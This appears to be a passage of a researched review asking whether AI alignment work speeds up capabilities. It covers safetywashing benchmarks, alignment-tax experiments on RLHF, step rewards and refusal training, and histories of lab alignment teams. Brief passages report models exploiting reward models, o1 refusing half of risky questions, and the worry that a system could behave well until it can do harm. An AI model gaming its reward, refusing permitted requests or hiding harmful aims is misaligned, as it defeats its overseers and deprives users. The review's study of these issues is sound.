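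The correlations don't show how common any of this is, and the study doesn't count cases, but it does give one example from a developer. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a set of ambiguous questions and a companion set in which the text settles the answer. The companion set is mainly a reading test, which BBQ's makers present as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Its scores correlate with capability at 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous set. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the companion set as a safety measure.

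The researchers recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark design it to have a low correlation with capability and report that correlation. They have little confidence in rules about how to use a benchmark, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, because people writing later papers tend to ignore them. They prefer that the scoring formula remove the effect of capability, as the narrower calibration measure does.

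### The balance test

This advice builds on *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which turns the rule that safety must improve relative to capability into a balance test. A researcher applies a method, then measures the change in both a safety score and an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

The paper includes a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work, and six of its questions concern this balance. Researchers have to explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and to name a way in which it could hasten capability or catastrophic risk. They also say whether it:

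- advances tasks that capability researchers already work on;
- serves general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness;
- improves a skill that goes with general cognitive ability or education in people;
- improves safety along with, or as a result of, other advances in AI.

A "yes" to one of these questions is a warning sign but isn't conclusive. RLHF does badly on this test because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika's favourable example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving general capability.

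They also argue that safety researchers don't need to advance capability to study future dangers, because the rest of the field will advance it anyway and there are plenty of neglected safety problems to work on in the meantime.

Like other arguments from ratios, the balance test ignores timing. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a stricter standard: avoid capability externalities altogether. For work that meets it, d, which is how much sooner the research brings dangerous AI, is close to zero, at least when counting only effects on the models' own abilities. Such work could still speed up deployment in the way Dai describes.

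### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation between safety and capability scores can arise in several ways. More capable models may be better at the safety task, or the two tests may measure the same skill. Newer models may have had both more computing power and more safety training. Or safety training may have made the models more capable. Only the last explanation supports the claim that safety work speeds up AI, and a correlation across models cannot distinguish it from the others. The results for training computation suggest that much of the correlation arises because greater capability raises safety scores.

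A reader made a similar objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary. The reader noted that more capable models usually came out later and probably had more safety work done on them. A developer could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but called them a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow.

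Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend less effort on properties that improve with capability anyway. That is a sensible first guess, but a rank correlation does not measure how good the best model is. Model D in the invented example is the most truthful of the four and still gets 30% of the questions wrong. Improvement may also come too late. If models become dangerous before they become reliably honest, honesty is still part of the alignment work that has to be finished before then. Ren and colleagues also accept that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

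Low correlations need care too. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero, and it would be useless.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says that the ideal training technique would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that every more capable model is also safer. But such a technique would raise the correlations between safety and capability scores, and by the study's own measure those benchmarks would then look open to safetywashing. The correlations therefore have to be read together with how the models were trained. Training may already affect the correlations in the study's data. Resistance to jailbreaks written by people correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models, many of which had learned to refuse harmful requests.

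The models are also old, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and all had openly available weights. The team compared GPT-4o separately on ten capability tests and found it clearly ahead of the rest. Correlations can change from one generation to the next. TruthfulQA scores seemed to correlate less with capability among weaker models, and the team thought the same might be true of sycophancy.

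### Newer studies

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, grouped by what their makers said they measured. Tests of different capabilities ranked the models about as similarly as tests of the same capability did, which fits the idea that capability scores share one component. But two safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, so a model's high score for "bias" or "refusal" on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its score on another benchmark with that label.

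They also found that BBQ's accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so the problem that Ren and colleagues pointed out in 2024 remains.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Its usual score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge "tracks capability" therefore depends on which score is used. F1 is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

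The same study shows that a small sample can easily mislead. In a sample of seven models, recognising safe records seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of these had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, many of them different sizes of the same model, so their moderate correlations deserve more caution than their very high ones.

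Safety scores that measure behaviour rather than knowledge can be very weakly correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on capability, but Gemini was among the models most inclined to act unsafely and Claude was much less inclined to. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. If so, safety work can make agents safer in ways that scaling up does not.

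*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a more capable model may deserve a worse safety score because, for example, GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

These studies address somewhat different questions from Ren and colleagues, so they don't update the estimate of "around half", which describes models from 2024 and earlier. They mostly suggest that safety scores shouldn't be treated as a single category, because tests of a model's knowledge are likely to track capability, while tests of how it tends to behave may not.

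### When a safety test becomes a capability target

A test that came from safety work can also be relabeled as a capability test when capability researchers take it up. GPQA's makers hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, but Wang and colleagues use it as half of their measure of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues list Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark, while *PropensityBench* uses Chatbot Arena ratings as its measure of capability.

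SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. An AI agent edits the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks, because a model that can do software engineering on its own might also act autonomously in dangerous ways. But some of the tasks were impossible or unfair, so the scores understated what models could do.

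OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company fixed problems with the SWE-bench coding test, working with the original researchers and with support from its Preparedness team. The team had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached a given capability level, from benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified as a diagnostic to measure danger, so its scores were meant to track capability closely. It then became a standard number in the launch announcements of frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting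 AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that labs use coding scores to promote their models and companies use them to decide which tools to buy.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so they had been trained on that material. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

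OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Developers have switched to other tests. Cognition's launch announcement for a coding model, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), compares the model with rivals on five benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified. The company also advertises a rise from 12.1% to 27.3% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) keeps 76 of its 100 new tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3% on that benchmark.

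It is harder to say whether SWE-bench Verified sped up AI progress. With a cleaner test, engineers can judge more reliably which changes help, and a public ranking gives labs a reason to compete. But the original SWE-bench, created by academics, was already one of the most popular coding tests, and labs had strong commercial reasons to build better coding models. Some of the later gains in scores also came from memorised answers, which do not make a model more capable. The safety team probably improved a test that labs were already trying to do well on, so any time lost is likely to be small. The work also helped OpenAI assess risk, because an unfair test could have led the company to underestimate a dangerous model's abilities.

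## Training experiments in which alignment methods changed capability

Training experiments can show what correlations across finished models cannot: whether an alignment method made a model more capable. Researchers often report the result as an alignment tax, the capability that a model loses when it becomes safer:

tax = score before training − score after training

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in reasoning performance from the model just before safety training, so a negative tax is a gain. Other studies used different baselines and tests, and the same method can lower performance on one measure and raise it on another.

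### How RLHF works

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls RLHF the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capability. RLHF starts from a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since either could follow on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

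1. The contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors compared answers that the model had written, ranking between four and nine at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

3. A second model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give every answer a score s. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

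   probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores two points more, it predicts 88%.

4. In reinforcement learning, the main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and too much training against it produces answers that score well without being good. The last step therefore maximises

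s − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_old is the probability that the model gave to an answer before reinforcement learning, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the old behaviour.

A better score after RLHF can mean that the model learned something new or that an ability it already had became easier to use. One check is to give the model from before RLHF a better prompt, such as one with a few solved examples. If it then does as well as the model after RLHF, it already had the ability. A gain that any skilled user could have got from a prompt probably brings dangerous AI closer by less than a new ability would. It still matters, because most users lack that skill, and an ability few people can use is worth less to a company.

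### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of that GPT-3.

The model that lost that second contest was plain GPT-3, which also lost when its prompt included a few examples. *What just happened?* mistakenly describes it as a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and uses the result against Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. The mix-up probably comes from a chart that shows how often each model beat a 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as a yardstick because it performed near the middle of the group.

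The same paper includes a comparison that does bear on the dispute, in which InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore added something to imitation, as Ngo argues, though this is a much less dramatic result than making up for a hundredfold difference in size. It is also unclear whether more and better example dialogues would have closed the gap.

Prompting achieved some of the improvement without any training. Adding examples to the large GPT-3's prompt reduced how often it lost to the large InstructGPT from 85% to 71%. People can also prefer a less capable model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, against 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The large InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time,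 so RLHF had little effect on this task compared with model size.

RLHF lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, French-to-English translation, and choosing the sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of the original training on predicting ordinary text into RLHF. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored below it in reading comprehension and translation. Raising β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked less well because it greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

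Whether alignment training made InstructGPT less capable depends on the test. Standard benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A customer could reasonably find the model much more capable even if its benchmark scores fell slightly.

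Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This matters to anyone worried about capability externalities, because it means a lab could get a far more useful product out of a model it already had.

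InstructGPT's safety gains were mixed. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when told to be toxic. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, so the model mostly learned to follow instructions.

### Larger models paid less

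*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model into abuse or into helping with crimes such as a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer.

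The effect of RLHF on capability depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, a loss the team called severe. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained solved examples. This would be expected if RLHF had taught the large models to recognise what a question required but left their knowledge much as it was, because solved examples give a model without RLHF the same help.

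RLHF also made the larger models modestly better at writing short programs. The models had already been trained on Python code, and the team based the RLHF on ordinary conversations with almost no code in them. The team got slightly better results without RLHF by putting a couple of code examples in the model's prompt. RLHF didn't help when the prompt contained buggy code.

Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research done only on small models could mislead people about large ones. One possible reason for the difference between small and large models is that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

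Harmlessness did conflict with helpfulness. A reward model trained on only one of the two did much worse than chance at judging the other, because the most helpful reply to someone asking how to rob a bank, for example, is also the most harmful. The conflict was again weaker in larger models. When the team increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, a 13-million-parameter reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while a 52-billion-parameter one lost 1.5%.

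### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A reward model can score a solution to a maths problem by its final answer (outcome supervision) or by each step (process supervision). Under outcome supervision, a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full reward. Alignment researchers like process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, and because a system rewarded only for good results may learn to produce them in ways nobody intended.

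*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared reward models trained on feedback about individual steps with reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right. A version of GPT-4 wrote 75,000 solutions to maths problems, and people labelled about 800,000 of the steps as good, bad or neutral. The reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution scores 0.90 if every step is 99% likely to be right, but 0.27 if the probability for one of those steps drops to 30%.

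The team tested the reward models by having them choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of hard competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which treats process supervision only as a capability technique, puts its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%. On recent science and maths exams that the models could not have seen, the scores were 72.9% with step labels, 63.8% with answer labels, and 61.3% when choosing the most common answer.

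The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team also compared small reward models trained on identical solutions. The large step-by-step reward model labelled these solutions in place of humans. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. An earlier DeepMind study had found little difference between the methods on grade-school maths, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that study's smaller number of step labels.

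"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and expressed the hope that this would encourage developers to adopt it. The paper gives good evidence that the method improves capability, but it argues for the alignment benefit without testing it. The team measured only how often the final answer was right. They also never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show whether step rewards make a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. Their baseline was another way of training a reward model, whereas an alignment tax in the strict sense compares a model before and after safety training.

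### Whether step rewards led to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These models could plausibly have grown out of process supervision, which would make an alignment idea the source of one of the largest recent jumps in capability.

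*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The training included no demonstrations of how to reason. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

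DeepSeek tried step-level rewards and gave them up for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, the model learns to exploit a reward model that scores steps, so the reward model must be retrained repeatedly. DeepSeek still found step-level scoring good for picking the best of several finished answers, the only use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

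DeepSeek's base model had learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might already have picked up their style of reasoning. To test this, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That is a far smaller success, but it suggests that rewarding answers can improve reasoning without any earlier reasoning model to copy.

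So a lab can build a strong reasoning model without step rewards. DeepSeek's experience doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, and *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that its failed attempts to use step rewards don't prove that they can't work. If step rewards helped OpenAI build a reasoning model first, the four-month gap between o1 and R1 gives a rough idea of how much they could have mattered, though DeepSeek also had o1's success to motivate it.

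Process supervision still had smaller effects on later work. Researchers automated the labelling of steps. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that judge steps by sampling, which roughly means having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the OpenAI result in support of a program that checks the intermediate arithmetic and sources in a model's answers. The 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for testing became a standard capability benchmark, MATH-500, on which R1 scored 97.3%.

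### A spillover from interpretability

The best-documented case of interpretability helping people build better models involves induction heads, small mechanisms found inside Transformers, the usual design for language models. When a word recurs, an induction head finds its last appearance and copies what followed it. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

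Transformers use attention, which compares every word with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models keep a running summary instead. They need less computation on long texts but were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used induction heads to find out why. They gave small models a string of symbols and asked which symbol had followed a special marker earlier. In a related task, associative recall, the models had to remember several pairs of symbols.

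| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Older state space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing distant words. The team designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores recent symbols, another holds a chosen symbol for the rest of the text, and multiplying signals lets the layer compare words.

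H3 also did better than Gated State Spaces on real language. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. On a set of web text, H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a Transformer. With two attention layers added, H3 scored 19.6, which beat the Transformer, but Gated State Spaces scored 19.8 with the same addition. Applying the lesson from induction heads therefore lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points once the models had some attention. The team built hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which were small even then.

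The other design usually mentioned as a spillover is Hyena, a convolutional language model introduced in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), though interpretability's influence on H3 is better documented. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later created the better-known state space model Mamba with Albert Gu. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites both H3 and Mamba, along with a 2024 paper whose title says that Transformers are still better at copying. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses attention. Nobody seems to have measured whether H3 or Hyena made any frontier model arrive sooner, and with so little evidence that they did, the safest estimate of the time lost is close to zero. Still, the case shows that interpretability can help engineers identify an ability a design lacks, and a later finding might do so for a design that matters more.

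### The safety tax in reasoning models

Newer experiments have found large losses in capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, using either of two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every example has the same short thought followed by a refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, has long chains of reasoning. The accuracy below is an average over AIME, MATH-500 and the science test GPQA.

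| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset almost eliminated these answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. Training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, reduced reasoning ability less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported that the dataset could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce this.

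"Safety Tax" says that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Its results suggest that the trade-off depends heavily on the examples. A model trained for five passes on a thousand examples containing the same short thought may well learn to stop thinking, whatever the topic. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. The researchers guess that this was because the examples came from a related model and so resembled what this one would have written anyway. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer. The AIME results also need care, because the test has only 30 questions. Three of them account for nearly half of the total drop in s1.1-32B's scores after SafeChain training.

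Other researchers have since looked for safety training methods that reduce capability less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. This is hard to reconcile with DirectRefusal's results and suggests that length alone does not explain the loss of capability. The method in *SAVeR²* first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then trains it on selected examples of moderate difficulty using several verifiable rewards.

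Alignment training does not always reduce general performance. The larger models of Bai and colleagues improved on most tests, and R1's AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8% in a final round of training that mixed rewards for correct reasoning with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its GPQA score barely changed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in defining the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. It reports that averaging or otherwise merging models reduced the performance loss from RLHF better than other fixes, though a slight loss remained.

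R1 is not a clear counterexample either, because the reasoning rewards may have masked a loss of capability from safety training, and because that training did not achieve very much. When DeepSeek attacked the finished model with jailbreaks, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe. More extensive safety training might have reduced capability more.

Alignment methods can make a model less useful even if they don't weaken its reasoning. DeepSeek tested several models on 1,120 risky questions and found that o1 gave unsafe answers to 9.0% and refused 50.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as safe, giving unsafe answers to 10.7%, but it refused only 3.6% and mostly offered a safe reply instead.

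### Which methods add capability and which cost it

RLHF adds usable capability to large models but, on the evidence from 2022, little or no knowledge. Developers now use RLHF routinely, so a new alignment method has to improve on models that already have this gain, and it may not bring another as large. Step-by-step rewards help a system choose among answers, but DeepSeek found them a poor way to train reasoning. Teaching a finished reasoning model to refuse has usually reduced its capability, by anywhere from one point to more than thirty.

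Safety methods that leave the model unchanged neither raise nor lower its capability. Bai and colleagues built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to measure how far a request is from ordinary helpful conversations. With only ten examples of harmful requests, the detector could tell a harmful request from an ordinary one about 94% of the time when shown one of each. DeepSeek runs a separate filter around R1, which cut the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, but people who download R1 and run it themselves do not get the filter.

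Both OpenAI papers argue that developers under pressure will avoid alignment techniques that make a model worse, and present a low or negative alignment tax as good news for that reason. If they are right, the techniques that spread furthest will tend to be those that add the most capability, even if no one in the safety team is trying to speed up capability progress.

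## Case histories of alignment teams and the rise of chatbots

Case histories are needed to judge whether RLHF brought chatbots, and the money that followed them, sooner, because training experiments can't show this. The fullest is Ngo's *What just happened?*, published in the summer of 2026. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw part of the history himself. For the rest, he draws on colleagues and on two books about the industry, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Christiano, the researcher Ngo discusses most, had given his own account three years earlier. The two men disagree much more about what the events mean than about what happened.

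### OpenAI, from human feedback to ChatGPT

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on human feedback. He saw training on human judgements as the simplest plausible way to align an AI, but expected it to fail once people could no longer judge the consequences of its actions, or once a system could behave well until it was able to do harm too fast for anyone to stop. He was more interested in fixes for these problems, such as iterated amplification, which would combine many imitations of a person into a system more capable than that person. But the fixes also required models to learn from expensive human judgements. Most researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, and he intended RLHF to show that it could be done.

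Amodei, then Christiano's manager and now head of Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people's feedback from the start instead of simulating it. In the first experiments, agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Irving arrived in mid-2017 with a similar plan, which was to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

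Meanwhile, OpenAI was making its language models much bigger. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first, GPT-1. According to Ngo, Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely on the grounds that this would help alignment research. Amodei made that argument at the time, telling Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to make them stronger. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

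Mallaby counts Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling GPT-2. This matters for assigning responsibility because RLHF and scaling were separate decisions. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says the best argument that there was a harmful effect is about safety-minded people who helped train large language models, and has little to do with RLHF.

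By 2021, John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Schulman had co-written an early paper on AI safety problems but worked mainly on reinforcement learning. Ngo remembers him presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time confirms in the comments that people made this argument, and says he told everyone involved it was a bad one.

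InstructGPT came more directly from the alignment team. Christiano's group had refined its RLHF results until they seemed ready for use in products. Some members began applying them, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort in a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the alignment team. The work gave OpenAI a model that followed its customers' instructions far better than plain GPT-3 did.

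ChatGPT followed in late 2022. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code and used ideas from InstructGPT. A researcher close to the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web," meaning that the developers kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

The ChatGPT launch was the step that brought in the money, and it has the least evidence of a safety motive. Ngo doesn't remember how, or whether, the team justified it in safety terms, but he supposes they thought someone else would do it otherwise. When a reader asked whether the ChatGPT team had included people who cared a lot about alignment, another answered that Leike had announced the product on social media. The first reader couldn't find the announcement and wondered whether it had been for a different model.

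So alignment researchers supplied the training method and much of the groundwork, and an alignment argument helped justify the larger models. It is unknown whether safety thinking had any part in the decision to release a free chatbot to everyone.

### DeepMind, Gopher and Sparrow

DeepMind had AI safety researchers well before it had a large language model. Its co-founder Shane Legg, who had given talks about the risks of AGI, set up a technical safety team and a secretive team that tried to build AGI. Some staff called the AGI team the "danger team". It trained AIs to control characters in virtual worlds, because the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI believed AGI needed some kind of body. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, thought language had limited value without experience of the real world.

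Irving's move from OpenAI changed this. In Mallaby's account, which Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues about them, but he warned that they had to do better. He also argued that language already contains what people have learned from the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot that his team trained with RLHF and presented as an advance in aligning dialogue agents.

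Ngo remembers two safety arguments for this work: that good safety research needed larger models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual agents, which learned mostly by reinforcement. Ngo doubts that people made the second argument sincerely, since anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because RLHF applies only a limited amount of reinforcement to a model that has already learned from human text. Someone could reasonably consider that safer than an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world.

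DeepMind gained a great deal from Sparrow. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo considers the work important for Gemini, Google's current family of models. How much time Irving's arrival saved is less clear. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which would have given DeepMind a strong reason to take language models seriously even without him, so he may have brought the change forward by months rather than years.

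Irving's presence also had a benefit that Ngo doesn't mention. A commenter who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018 recalls that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Changing that took months of internal argument, and the commenter says the arrival of people like Irving helped.

### Anthropic and the origins of Claude

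Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. As Ngo quotes it, the paper says that alignment researchers once had an excuse for working on small or theoretical problems, because there was no general and highly capable AI to study. It says that large language models had removed this excuse, so it was time to "tackle alignment directly".

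Ngo complains that Anthropic invented an assistant, the forerunner of Claude, in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer. That is a fair description of what the project produced. But the paper's title calls the assistant a laboratory, and nobody can test whether an assistant is honest without having an assistant to test. *What just happened?* doesn't settle whether Anthropic had to build it.

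Anthropic next trained an assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI and DeepMind had done. Constitutional AI then replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI, which judged answers against a written list of principles. The safety purpose was to supervise models without relying on people for every judgement, and the method also gave Anthropic a cheaper training signal. Ngo sees this as the point where the original plan was lost. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came, and that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI.

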